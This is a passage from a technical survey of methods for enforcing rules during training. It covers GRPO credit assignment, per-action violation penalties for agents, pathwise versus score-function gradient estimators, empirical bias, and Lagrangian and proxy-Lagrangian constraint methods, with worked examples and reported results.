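It also gives every word in an answer the same credit. If one sentence in a long reply discloses something confidential, training lowers the probability of the whole reply, including the harmless sentences. In conversations with several turns, GRPO's baseline reflects only the opening prompt, which adds noise to the gradient but does not bias it. Mishra and colleagues claim that it does, but their own proof shows that a baseline fixed before an action cannot bias the gradient. Rewards from earlier turns also add noise without bias.

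When all the answers in a group get the same score, every value is zero and the rule provides no gradient. *ExTra* (2026) notes that only a separate penalty for drifting from the original model, if there is one, still affects training. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the chance of identical scores as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that an answer violates the rule and G is the number of answers in the group.

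| Violation rate per answer | Identical scores, groups of 8 | Identical scores, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost never |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 94% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that breaks the rule 99.9% of the time gets as little gradient as one that breaks it 0.1% of the time. Even when a group has mixed scores, *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) observes that the gradient is noisiest at success rates near zero, where it depends on one or two trajectories. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a short trial run to predict which prompts will keep producing mixed scores. Concentrating on those prompts improved accuracy on mathematics and logic problems.

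*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) applies rule checks to a customer-support agent. In one case, the customer was invited by a friend, and the company's database shows the friend's bonus for inviting them. Quoting it is accurate but breaks the disclosure rules. A judge compares the sampled answers and gives them all full compliance credit if none breaks a rule, so the agent earns no extra credit by refusing to answer.

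A violating answer keeps at least 40% of the reward it would otherwise have earned, so an excellent answer that breaks a rule could score 0.4 while a poor but compliant one scores 0.3. Training would then favour the violating answer, even with a perfect judge and an exact gradient.

### Penalising actions during a task

A reward for finishing a task can leave out the rules entirely. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) give the example of an agent that makes phone calls on someone's behalf. Calling outside business hours or skipping a required identity check may help it finish. Their method keeps the reward for success and adds a rule checker that examines every action.

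The checker is ordinary code that looks at the current state and the proposed action. If the action breaks a rule, its words get a penalty, and if it meets a requirement, such as completing the identity check, they get a credit. This solves part of GRPO's credit problem, because the penalty no longer falls on the whole trajectory. Li and Shi scale the path scores separately from the task reward so that neither dominates. They also start training with a few examples of compliant behaviour, and phase out the path scores once the agent reliably follows the rules.

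On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on success broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the full method, close to 100% of episodes had no violations, and success remained high. The table shows results on TerminalBench, where a model with 4 billion parameters does tasks by typing shell commands. The rules forbid destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Values are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations where Li and Shi give them.

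| Measure | Success reward only | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Task success | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and not because the agent did less. But it rarely completed a task under either method, so we cannot tell from the table whether a more capable agent would keep its success rate. The agent also still averaged 0.66 destructive commands per episode, which is far from compliance.

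The path scores help partly because they can differ when the task rewards do not. If every attempt in a group fails, the task reward gives no gradient, but some attempts may have broken a rule while others followed it. In a software-repair test, a model that solved essentially no tasks still learned to run more tests and repeat fewer failed commands, though it never began to fix the bugs. The penalty adds this signal only while violations are reasonably common, so the signal fades as the agent improves.

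### The collapse into inaction

An agent that receives only penalties can do best by doing nothing. Suppose each phone call has a 10% chance of a violation, with a penalty of 1. Calling then scores −0.1 on average, and staying silent scores 0. If 30% of calls succeed, calling is worthwhile only when the reward for success exceeds one-third.

Li and Shi observed this collapse in a 30-billion-parameter model learning to prove theorems. With a penalty for invalid proof steps and no other reward, success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. With an added credit for progress, one run reached a 100% success rate, but the other two still collapsed. All the versions without a penalty kept making progress.

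They recommend penalising what an agent does and never what it omits. A penalty for "an unproductive step" fails this test, because the easiest way to avoid it is to take no steps. Engineers can often rewrite a duty as a ban on a specific action, so "check the customer's identity" becomes "do not open the account before checking the customer's identity". A rule such as "reach the charging dock within a minute" has no single offending action, so engineers have to enforce it through the reward for completing the task.

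Rewriting a rule this way is not always enough. On an airline customer-service benchmark, Li and Shi penalised an agent for taking risky actions without the proper preliminary steps. The agent soon stopped taking those actions at all, even though it was also rewarded for success. Rules based on the airline's policies prevented this collapse, but on average they did no better than the success reward alone.

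The checker also has to be accurate. In another customer-service test, penalties from fixed code left 0.38 violations per episode, compared with 0.94 when the model judged its own actions. The model caught every violation but also flagged some compliant actions, and Li and Shi attribute the difference to those false alarms.

### Unbiased gradients without compliance

The plain score-function estimator gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected number of violations under the original rule, so there is no relaxation gap. Unbiasedness only describes the average of many gradient estimates, so it does not guarantee that training will reach a compliant policy.

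Training can stall because the expected count is itself almost flat. If the robot at the start of this section takes the wide route once in a million runs, the slope of the expected count is only 0.000002. Li and Shi built a task with this problem. To change a protected file, an agent first had to read an access list and request permission. Otherwise the system reported success but changed nothing. The model never read the list, even when its instructions told it to, so every method that relied on rewards alone stayed at zero success. A single demonstration raised success on new cases to 100%.

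The randomness that makes the gradient possible can also cause violations. If the robot plans to pass 1.5 m from a person and its position varies normally with a standard deviation of 10 cm, it still comes within 1.2 m about once in 740 passes. Planning a wider path makes this rarer but never impossible, because a normal distribution has no bounds. Switching off the randomness after training may remove these violations, but the violations measured during training were those of the random policy.

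Finally, an objective that subtracts the expected penalty can make it worthwhile to risk breaking the rule. If a shortcut adds 1 to the task reward and has a 0.1% chance of causing a violation, which carries a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is only 0.1. The optimal policy therefore takes the shortcut, and even an exact gradient would lead to that policy. Preventing this requires a larger penalty or a direct limit on the violation probability.

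## Score-function gradients compared with gradients through a relaxation

Engineers who train on a relaxation usually compute its gradient with the *pathwise estimator*, which differentiates each simulated run and averages the results. When the loss is smooth, this estimator is usually much less noisy than the score-function estimator, which uses only the number of violations in each run. But because the pathwise estimator depends entirely on the slope of the loss, a step in the loss can make it wrong without any visible sign of error.

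The pathwise estimator works by separating the randomness from the parameters. Suppose a robot plans to pass a person with a violation margin of θ, and its actual margin is z = θ + 0.1ε metres, where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If ε stays the same, raising θ by 1 cm raises z by 1 cm. The estimator therefore holds ε fixed, differentiates the loss L in each run, and averages:

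∇E[L(θ + 0.1ε)] = E[∇L(θ + 0.1ε)].

The two sides are equal if the loss has no jumps and does not change too steeply, even if it has kinks. Asadulaev and colleagues note that the score-function and pathwise estimators have the same average for a smooth loss and noise of this kind.

### A step with random noise

Suppose the robot plans to pass at exactly 1.2 m, so θ = 0 and half of its runs break the rule. Moving the planned path 1 cm closer raises the violation rate to about 54%. The true slope of the violation rate is 3.99 per metre.

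The pathwise estimate is 0 because the indicator is flat in every run. The measured variance is also 0, which would normally suggest a very precise estimate. Suh and colleagues use this example to show that the estimator is biased at a jump and that extra runs will not reveal the bias. The estimator misses the runs that cross the limit as θ changes. Those runs contribute to the gradient the height of the jump, 1, multiplied by the probability density of z at the limit, 3.99 per metre.

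For this kind of noise, the score-function estimate for each run is the violation count multiplied by ε/0.1. The estimates average 3.99, which is the correct slope. With a baseline of 0.5, the standard deviation of a single estimate is about 3.0, so a batch of 100 runs gives the slope to within about 0.3.

In a loss with several terms, the pathwise gradient can appear normal while omitting the rule's contribution. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (Khajwal, Ong and Wagner, 2023) gives an example with a cost of θ²/2 and a bonus of 1 whenever θ + ε is at least 0. The pathwise gradient reflects only the cost, so training settles at θ = 0. But a larger θ makes the bonus more likely, which moves the best value up to about 0.37.

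### Empirical bias

Replacing the step with a sigmoid makes the pathwise estimator correct on average for the relaxed loss. But a very steep sigmoid has almost the same problem as the step. At a temperature of 0.1 mm, its slope reaches 2,500 per metre at the limit and is below 0.5 per metre more than 1 mm away. Only 0.8% of runs land within 1 mm of the limit. About 85% of batches of 20 runs contain none of these runs, so both the estimated slope and the measured variance are close to 0.

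Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. A random quantity has (β, Δ, S)-empirical bias if, with probability at least 1 − β, it falls in a group of outcomes that all lie within S of the group's average, but that average differs from the quantity's true mean by at least Δ. In the sigmoid example, β is about 0.008, Δ is about 4 and S is about 0.5.

Their simplest example is a variable that equals 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 1/p − 1. If p is 0.001, about 90% of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros, so both the estimated mean and the sample variance are 0. A batch with one nonzero value gives an estimated mean of 10. Physics simulators can produce the same pattern when they replace the jump in a friction force with a narrow ramp. A narrower ramp is more realistic, but fewer runs fall within it.

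The table compares the two estimators for the robot at θ = 0. All values are per metre, and the score-function estimator uses a baseline of 0.5.

| Loss | True slope of the average loss | Standard deviation, pathwise | Standard deviation, score-function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, T = 10 cm | 2.07 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Sigmoid, T = 1 cm | 3.93 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Sigmoid, T = 0.1 mm | 3.99 | 81 | 3.0 |
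| Step | 3.99 | 0, but the average is wrong | 3.0 |

At a temperature of 10 cm, the pathwise estimator needs about a thirtieth as many runs as the score-function estimator for the same precision, but at 0.1 mm it needs about 700 times as many. The two are equally noisy at roughly 3 cm. However, at 10 cm the true slope of the smoothed loss is only about half that of the violation rate.

Empirical bias can change the solution training reaches as well as how long it takes. In one of Suh and colleagues' tests, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the goal is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Training with pathwise gradients kept improving the shot until the ball missed the bar, and training could not recover. With the score-function estimator, some random samples missed the bar early on, so training stopped at a safer shot.

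### Blending the two estimators

A *blended estimator* takes a weighted average of the two gradients,

g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀,

where g₁ is the pathwise estimate and g₀ is the score-function estimate. *Inverse-variance weighting* sets α = V₀/(V₀ + V₁), where V₁ and V₀ are their variances. This gives the least noisy blend if the two estimates are independent and the variances are accurate. At a step, however, the measured V₁ is 0, so α is 1 and all the weight goes to the wrong gradient.

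Suh and colleagues add a limit on the error when blending the pathwise and score-function estimates. They measure the difference B between the two estimates and calculate a margin of error e for the score-function estimate. They require e + αB to be at most a tolerance γ, where α is the weight on the pathwise estimate. Suppose the pathwise estimate is 0, the score-function estimate is 4, e is 0.6 and γ is 1. The largest permitted α is (1 − 0.6)/4 = 0.1, which gives a blended gradient of 3.6. If e alone exceeds γ, the method uses only the score-function estimate.

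The method succeeded on the bar task and on others with collisions and friction. But when Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, they found that the method needed a different tolerance for each task, from 0.005 to at least 10 million. It also performed poorly with few runs, because the margin of error was then so wide that the method discarded pathwise gradients even where they were reliable.

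Their alternative is a test for discontinuities. If the loss varies a lot from run to run, its slope must be large somewhere. Large differences in loss combined with small, similar slopes therefore suggest a jump. The test trusts the pathwise gradient only if

v + e ≥ 2(1 − c)Var(L)/s² − 2|g₁|²,

where v is the measured variance of the pathwise gradients, e is now an allowance for sampling error in v, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and c sets how far the loss may depart from a quadratic curve. If the test passes, the method uses inverse-variance weighting. Otherwise it uses only the score-function gradient.

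For the robot at the limit, the violation indicator has a variance of 0.25, and s² is 0.01. With c = 0.3, the right-hand side is 35 and v is 0, so the test detects the step. With a sigmoid at T = 10 cm, the right-hand side is about −2.5, so the test passes.

A setting of c = 0.3 worked on all of Suh and colleagues' tasks, and results hardly changed for values between 0.1 and 0.9. In the tests with a wall, a pivoting bar, friction and a tennis-like game, plain inverse-variance weighting stalled at the discontinuities, while the new method and a retuned version of Suh and colleagues' method got past them. Plain inverse-variance weighting was enough when one block pushed another through a stiff spring, because the spring made the pathwise gradients noisy and the measured variance reflected that noise.

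### Variance in robot control

Onoda and colleagues then asked whether empirical bias matters on standard robot-control tasks. They developed a version of inverse-variance weighting that needs no extra simulation. It chooses a separate α for each time step and each component of the action, based on the variance across parallel runs. A walking robot's pathwise gradient might be noisy when a foot hits the ground but accurate between foot contacts, and a single weight for the whole run cannot adjust for that.

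They tested it on CartPole and on two simulated walking robots, Ant and Hopper. To make the contacts harsher, they raised the ground's stiffness to 10 times the usual value for Ant and 50 times for Hopper.

| Task | Pathwise only | Score-function only | Inverse-variance weighting | Weighting at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Good | Worse than the others | Good | Good |
| Ant, stiff contact | Poor | Poor | Better | Best |
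| Hopper, stiff contact | Worst of these four | Better than pathwise only | Good | Best |

Onoda and colleagues tested Suh and colleagues' method on two walking robots with tolerances from 10 to 1 million, and it did not outperform plain inverse-variance weighting on either. If empirical bias had been the main obstacle, some tolerance should have helped. Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance was the larger problem in these tasks.

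This is good evidence about stiff contact, but it doesn't apply to rules that count violations. The slope of a stiff spring shows up in some runs, but the slope of a violation count is exactly 0 in every run. The count therefore adds nothing to the variance of the pathwise gradient, so estimating that variance better cannot help detect that the rule is missing from the gradient.

### Racing a quadrotor through gates

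*VisFly-Lab* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated quadrotors to race repeatedly through four gates in order. Smooth terms reward the quadrotor for approaching the next gate and flying steadily, and it gets a fixed bonus for passing through. Differentiating the simulator gives a gradient for the smooth terms but none for the bonus. Plain pathwise training did worst of the four algorithms compared and quickly settled into a poor solution. PPO, which does not need the reward's gradient, did much better.

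Their own method, ABPT, keeps the original bonus. It averages two objectives:

- the reward over a short simulated flight plus a learned prediction of later reward, differentiated through the simulator
- a learned prediction of the total reward from the starting state and first action, differentiated with respect to that action.

The second prediction includes the bonuses because the network learns it from the rewards the craft actually receives. The network's output is smooth, so it has a gradient even though the bonuses do not. ABPT also starts some flights from states the craft has already visited. ABPT earned the highest final reward in the racing task.

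When Li and colleagues removed the first objective, racing performance barely changed. Most of the useful gradient in that task therefore came from the learned prediction rather than the simulator. Removing the same objective in a landing task reduced performance considerably, because the smooth terms already guided the craft to the ground and the bonus only confirmed success.

They also tried replacing the gate bonus with a smooth reward based on the distance d to the gate in metres, either −5 ln(d + 0.01) or 1/(d + 0.05). With the second, the craft passed about as many gates as with ABPT, but results varied much more between training runs, and the reward encouraged the craft to hover near a gate instead of flying through.

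This happens because the relaxed reward at 10 cm from the gate is 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and the craft can collect it at every time step. The craft receives the original bonus only once, and only for passing through. If the reward switches to the next gate as soon as the craft passes the current one, flying through also makes the reward drop sharply, to about 0.2 if the next gate is 5 m away.

The relaxation therefore rewarded the craft for being near the gate rather than for passing through it. A lower temperature would not fix this, because even a very narrow peak around the gate would reward the craft for staying there. Rewarding progress is safer because hovering earns no reward. When Li and colleagues replaced the distance term with the speed of approach in a separate test, ABPT passed more gates, though plain pathwise training still failed.

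### Programs with branches

A rule check is often an "if" statement inside a larger program. Like Quera-Bofarull and colleagues, Khajwal and colleagues replace each branch with a sigmoid-weighted mixture of its two outcomes. They also prove when this works. At any fixed temperature, the pathwise gradient of the smoothed program is unbiased. As the temperature falls, the average result of the smoothed program approaches that of the original. Some temperature therefore keeps the difference between the two averages below any given tolerance for every permitted parameter value.

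The proof needs random noise in every condition. If a robot had no noise in its position, the average of the original rule would still be a step, and no smooth curve can stay close to a step everywhere. The condition must also have zero probability of landing exactly on the threshold. Khajwal and colleagues show what can go wrong with this program:

if 0 < 0, return θ² + 1; otherwise, return (θ − 1)².

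The condition is always false, so the result is lowest at θ = 1. But the sigmoid equals 0.5 at the threshold, whatever the temperature, so the smoothed program always returns the average of the two branches, which is lowest at θ = 0.5.

One study compared smoothing with three other estimators on several statistical models. The ordinary pathwise estimator settled on worse solutions on two of the models. On one of those two, the score-function estimator was so noisy that training did not converge. The third estimator, proposed by Lee, Yu and Yang in 2018, adds the missing contribution from runs that cross a threshold. It reached about the same results as smoothing but works only when the conditions are linear. After allowing for computing time, smoothing had between 2 and 3,000 times less variance.

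A fixed temperature still leaves a relaxation gap. Wagner, Khajwal and Ong (2024), in *Diagonalisation SGD*, lower the temperature at every training step and prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the original objective comes arbitrarily close to zero. The main condition limits how fast the temperature can fall. If γₖ is the size of step k and Vₖ bounds the average squared size of the gradient estimate at that step, then

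Σ γₖ = ∞ and Σ γₖ²Vₖ < ∞.

The first sum ensures that the parameters can move far enough during training, and the second prevents noise from overwhelming training. For the robot's single threshold, Vₖ grows roughly in proportion to 1/T. With step sizes of 1/k, the temperature can fall as 1/√k, because the terms of the second sum are then about 1/k^1.5 and the sum stays finite. If the temperature fell as 1/k, the terms would be about 1/k and the sum would be infinite. The sum would also be infinite if the temperature were halved at regular intervals forever.

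In experiments, this method was more stable than training at a fixed temperature, where the results depended heavily on the temperature chosen. But the theorem guarantees only that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. That point could be a poor local optimum or lie in a nearly flat region where the robot almost always breaks the rule.

### Gumbel-softmax for discrete actions

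If the policy chooses from a list, the pathwise estimator needs a smooth version of the choice as well as the rule. *Gumbel-softmax* provides one. It starts from an exact way of making a random choice: add a separate random number Gᵢ = −ln(−ln Uᵢ) to the log-probability of each option, where Uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, and pick the option with the largest total. It then replaces "pick the largest" with weights,

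yᵢ = e^((ln pᵢ + Gᵢ)/T) / Σ e^((ln pⱼ + Gⱼ)/T),

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and vary smoothly with the probabilities. As T approaches 0, one weight approaches 1 and the rest approach 0. At very high temperatures, all the weights are nearly equal, whatever the probabilities.

Suppose a car chooses among three lanes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5. The first lane has the largest total. At T = 1, the weights are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.11. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the weighted average puts the car about 1.95 m from the centre of the first lane, which is across the lane line. At T = 0.1, the weights are 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00, and the car is about 4 cm from the centre.

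In the first case, a clearance check would apply to a position the real car never takes. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* raises the same objection for chemical reactions, where the blended state can contain a fraction of a molecule. The straight-through version avoids this problem but introduces some bias. *Categorical Policies* (2025) describes both techniques for continuous control policies that include a discrete choice.

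The blended version can still work well when the gradient comes from a learned value function. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, uses it with a fixed temperature of 1 and reports that it performed well with up to about a million possible actions. Calculating a value for every action would be impractical at that scale.

In *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks*, Kirsch, Sgadari and colleagues (2026) used the straight-through version to train a controller that switches heating units on and off and sets their output. They differentiated through a model of the network and tested the controller on a separate, more detailed simulation. It cut operating costs by 30% compared with a standard set of rules.

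They also trained a version without the random numbers. It cost about the same to run but switched units on and off about ten times as often. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this to narrower decision margins. With random numbers, an option that is only slightly ahead often loses during training, so the controller learns wider margins, and small changes in temperature or demand are less likely to flip its decision.

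### Choosing an estimator

The pathwise estimator requires a differentiable model of the system. Without one, the score-function estimator is the simpler choice. It also suits language models because their actions are discrete.

With a good model, the pathwise estimator has the greatest advantage when there are many actions and the loss is smooth. Suh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the score-function estimator's variance. The bound is proportional to the number of time steps multiplied by the number of action components, and it does not depend on how steep the loss is. For a seven-joint arm that acts for 200 steps, the bound is 1,400 times as high as for one joint that acts for a single step, other things being equal.

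Score-function gradients can work better than pathwise gradients when the relaxed function is steep. When Suh and colleagues simulated one block pushing another through a spring, pathwise training did better with a spring constant of 10 and score-function training did better with 1,000.

Long tasks can also make pathwise gradients explode. If each step magnifies a small change by 5%, the effect grows about 17,000-fold over 200 steps. In a simulated double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, the pathwise estimator became noisier than the score-function estimator as the task got longer. One remedy is to differentiate through only a short part of the task and use a learned value function for the rest. But this works less well when an action has delayed effects, such as storing heat for use several hours later. Kirsch and colleagues therefore trained through complete simulated trajectories.

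A gradual relaxation works better than the score-function estimator when violations are rare. If the robot plans to pass at 1.5 m with the same 10 cm variation, most batches of 100 runs contain no violations and so provide no useful signal for the score-function estimator. A sigmoid at T = 10 cm has a nonzero gradient in every run because it also penalises near misses.

However, the gradual sigmoid does not measure the violation rate. Its average slope here is about 0.60 per metre, while the true slope of the violation rate is 0.044. If the loss also rewards a short route, training will weight extra distance from the person about 13 times as heavily as the original rule implies.

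## Enforcing the original rule while training on the relaxed one

A gradual sigmoid can give an inaccurate estimate of how often a robot breaks a rule and still show which way to move the robot's path. Engineers can therefore use the relaxation to choose the direction of each update and the original rule to set the relaxation's weight. SearchFair does this for one fairness rule by retraining a classifier with different weights on the relaxation and counting the classifier's decisions each time. *Lagrange multipliers* are weights that are adjusted during training, so they can handle several rules at once.

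### Penalties with a fixed weight

In the earlier example, each metre closer to the person reduced the travel term of the robot's loss by 0.1, and a quadratic penalty left a 5 cm intrusion. Making that penalty ten times as large still leaves a 5 mm intrusion, because the penalty for small violations is tiny. The first millimetre of intrusion adds 0.00001 to the penalty but reduces the travel term by 0.0001.

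An absolute-value penalty, w max(0, z), has a slope of w as soon as the intrusion begins. If the weight w is above 0.1, the penalty for any intrusion exceeds the gain from it, so the best path stops exactly at the limit. This is called an *exact penalty* because a large enough finite weight removes the violation completely. The critical weight, 0.1, is the Lagrange multiplier for this rule, which is how much the robot would gain per metre if the engineer relaxed the limit slightly.

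The drawback of an exact penalty is its kink at the limit. With w = 10 and a step size of 0.01, a 1 mm intrusion makes the next update move the path 9.9 cm away from the person. The path then moves back by 1 mm per update until it intrudes again. Smaller steps reduce the jumping but slow training. An exact penalty also enforces only the function it penalises, so penalising a relaxed rule enforces only the relaxed rule. Penalising a violation count still provides no gradient.

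The choice between a stiff penalty and a soft one also matters inside a controller. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU* (Zhang, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) studies *model predictive control*, in which a controller repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem to plan its next few actions. In the paper's simplest test, an object has to follow a target that it cannot reach because its acceleration must stay between −1 and 1. Training adjusts only the weight that the controller puts on following the target. The planning problem allows a plan to exceed the acceleration limit but penalises it for doing so, and training differentiates through the finished plan.

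With a quadratic penalty weight of 1,000, the plans almost obeyed the acceleration limit. But the training loss had kinks wherever an acceleration reached or left its limit, and gradient descent stalled there. With a weight of 1, training converged from both starting values, 0.1 and 10, but to a biased parameter. Training had tuned the controller for plans that could exceed the limit with little penalty, so the parameter performed worse than the best one when the limit was strictly enforced.

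A *log barrier* worked better. It adds −κ ln(ν) to the planning cost, where ν is the remaining distance to the limit and κ sets the amount of smoothing. The cost grows without bound as ν approaches zero, so the plan stays inside the limit. Training reached the best value, 1.10, from both starting points when κ was large enough, but stalled again when κ was too small, as it does with a sigmoid whose temperature is too low.

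### Adjusting the weight during training

For a limit on violations, let g(θ) be the violation rate minus the permitted rate, so that the rule requires g(θ) ≤ 0. The *Lagrangian* of a problem with m such constraints is

L(θ, λ) = g₀(θ) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(θ),

where g₀ is the ordinary loss and the multipliers λᵢ are never negative. Training changes θ to lower L and changes each λᵢ to raise it, usually with λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + ηgᵢ). The weight on a rule therefore grows while violations are too common and shrinks when there is room to spare.

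Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that engineers find limits easier to specify than penalty weights. A requirement to find 80% of the positive cases in India means the same thing however many other requirements the model has. Penalty weights can interact, so adding one may mean retuning the rest. But engineers still need to word limits carefully. For example, if no group's false positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the limit by raising the overall rate.

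The multipliers may also never settle. Suppose a robot has a narrow route that takes 10 seconds and always breaks the clearance rule, and a wide route that takes 12 seconds and never does. At most 10% of runs are allowed to break the rule. The Lagrangian is 10 + 0.9λ for the narrow route and 12 − 0.1λ for the wide one. While λ is below 2, the narrow route has the lower value, so the robot takes it and λ rises. Once λ passes 2, the robot switches to the wide route and λ falls until the narrow route is better again, so training alternates between the two indefinitely.

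A random mixture of the two models solves this problem. Taking the narrow route in 10% of runs meets the limit exactly and takes 11.8 seconds on average, less than always taking the wide route. Cotter and colleagues show that such mixtures can reach an equilibrium even when no single model can. However, the limit then applies only to the average. In the example, one of the two models breaks the rule every time the robot uses it.

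### The proxy-Lagrangian

The usual way to apply multipliers to a counting rule is to replace each gᵢ with a relaxation g̃ᵢ throughout, so the multipliers enforce the relaxed rule. For example, if the limit is a violation rate of 10%, the true rate is 8% and the relaxed rate is 30%, the multiplier keeps rising even though the model already satisfies the original rule.

Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the gradient for θ needs the slope of gᵢ. The gradient for λᵢ is simply the value of gᵢ, which the engineer can get by counting. Their *proxy-Lagrangian* therefore uses two different functions:

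L_θ = λ₁g₀(θ) + Σ λᵢ₊₁g̃ᵢ(θ)

L_λ = Σ λᵢ₊₁gᵢ(θ).

The weights λ₁ to λₘ₊₁ are non-negative and add up to 1, and λ₁ is the weight on the ordinary loss. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Change θ to lower L_θ, using the gradients of the relaxed constraints.
2. Count how often the updated model breaks each original rule.
3. Change λ to raise L_λ, which moves weight towards the rules that the model breaks too often and back to λ₁ if it breaks none.
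4. Store the model and start the next round.

In the example, the true rate is 2 percentage points below the limit, so the weight on the constraint falls and training depends more on the ordinary loss.

After T rounds, training returns a mixture of the stored models. Each model is drawn with probability proportional to λ₁ in its round, so models from rounds with serious violations are drawn less often. Cotter and colleagues prove that if each g̃ᵢ is an upper bound on gᵢ, the mixture's expected violation of every original constraint is at most ε_λ/λ̄₁. Here λ̄₁ is the average weight on the ordinary loss, and ε_λ measures how far the updates of λ fall short of the best possible. This shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. With one constraint on a violation rate, 10,000 rounds and λ̄₁ = 0.5, the bound on the excess over the limit is 4.7 percentage points. Reducing the bound to one point takes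 about 220,000 rounds.

The guarantee about the ordinary loss is weaker. The mixture does nearly as well as the best model that satisfies the relaxed constraints, which may be much worse than the best model that satisfies the original ones.

The proof assumes an *optimisation oracle*, a procedure that always finds parameters whose L_θ is within a small error ρ of its minimum. No known procedure does this for neural networks in general, so Cotter and colleagues use gradient descent instead. The proof still holds with gradient descent when the ordinary loss and the relaxed constraints are convex, even though the original constraints are not.

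Storing thousands of models is impractical, but m + 1 are enough. Once the engineer has measured every stored model's loss and violations, choosing the best mixture is a *linear program*, meaning that the objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns, here the T probabilities. A linear program of this kind has a best solution at a corner of the permitted region, where at least T constraints hold with equality. One of these is the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most m are limits on violations. The rest must come from probabilities that equal zero, so the mixture uses at most m + 1 models. In the two-route example, m is 1 and the mixture has two models.

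Cotter and colleagues compared the proxy-Lagrangian with a version that used the hinge for both θ and λ. The table gives test results for linear classifiers. Bank Marketing had five demographic parity constraints based on age, and Adult had four equality-of-opportunity constraints. "Excess" is the largest constraint violation in percentage points, and a negative value means that the classifier satisfied every constraint with a margin.

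| Method | Bank error (%) | Bank excess | Adult error (%) | Adult excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9.4 | 1.5 | 14.3 | 5.6 |
| Hinge for both, last model | 11.4 | −2.0 | 15.5 | −2.5 |
| Hinge for both, all models mixed | 11.2 | −1.8 | 14.8 | −4.4 |
| Hinge for both, at most m + 1 models | 9.5 | −0.3 | 14.4 | 0.3 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, last model | 9.5 | −0.4 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, all models mixed | 9.5 | −0.3 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
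| Proxy-Lagrangian, at most m + 1 models | 9.5 | 0.2 | 14.3 | 5.6 |

On Bank Marketing, the hinge was far too strict, and its last model predicted the same label for everyone. The proxy-Lagrangian's last model and full mixture met the constraints with little loss of accuracy, while its small mixture missed them by 0.2 points. But the hinge version did about as well once the linear program chose a small mixture from its models. The linear program also counts violations of the original rule, so much of the benefit may come from using that rule at any stage, not specifically to set the multipliers.

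On Adult, all three proxy-Lagrangian results broke the rule on new data, and the small mixture was no fairer than the unconstrained classifier. The mixture exceeded the limit by 1.8 points even on the training data. These results do not contradict the theorem, which allows for some error and does not cover new data. A simpler way of updating the weights, with no guarantee, produced a single model with an error of 14.3% that met the constraints on test data with 0.15 points to spare.

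### Safe steps and safe trajectories

A limit on a robot's violation rate can apply to time steps or to whole runs, and the two rates can be very different. Suppose each of a run's 100 steps is safe with probability 95%, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are safe is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so about 99.4% of runs contain a violation. If the robot instead breaks the rule at every step in 5% of runs and never in the rest, 5% of steps are still violations, but 95% of runs have none.

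For a rule such as "never hit anyone", the relevant measure is the share of runs with a violation. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) shows how to limit this share with a stricter rule about individual steps. If a run has n steps and the average probability that a step is safe is at least 1 − δ/n, then the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the sum of the violation probabilities at each step, which is at most n × δ/n = δ.

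For 100 steps and δ = 5%, steps must be safe 99.95% of the time on average. If steps are independent, 4.9% of runs then contain a violation, so the stricter rule allows almost the full 5%. The rule is much too strict when violations last for many steps. If the robot always stays too close for 20 steps once it enters the zone, the same limit allows violations in only 0.25% of runs.

The per-step rule is easier to train on because it is a sum over time, like an ordinary reward. The Lagrangian adds a bonus for each safe step, and the multiplier sets its size, so standard policy-gradient methods apply. But the stricter limit may be impossible to meet. Paternain and colleagues guarantee a solution only if some policy keeps the whole run safe with probability 1 − δ/n.

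The stricter limit can also reduce the reward. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the reduction is at most λ̂δ(n − 1)/n, where λ̂ is the best multiplier for the per-step problem. With λ̂ = 20, δ = 5% and 100 steps, the robot loses at most 0.99 units of reward. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any behaviour. Because λ̂ depends on δ, a smaller δ does not always mean a smaller reduction.

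### The gradient of the probability of a safe run

Training can avoid the stricter limit by working with the probability of a safe run directly. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive its gradient for a run that starts in a safe state:

∇P(safe run) = E[G Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)],

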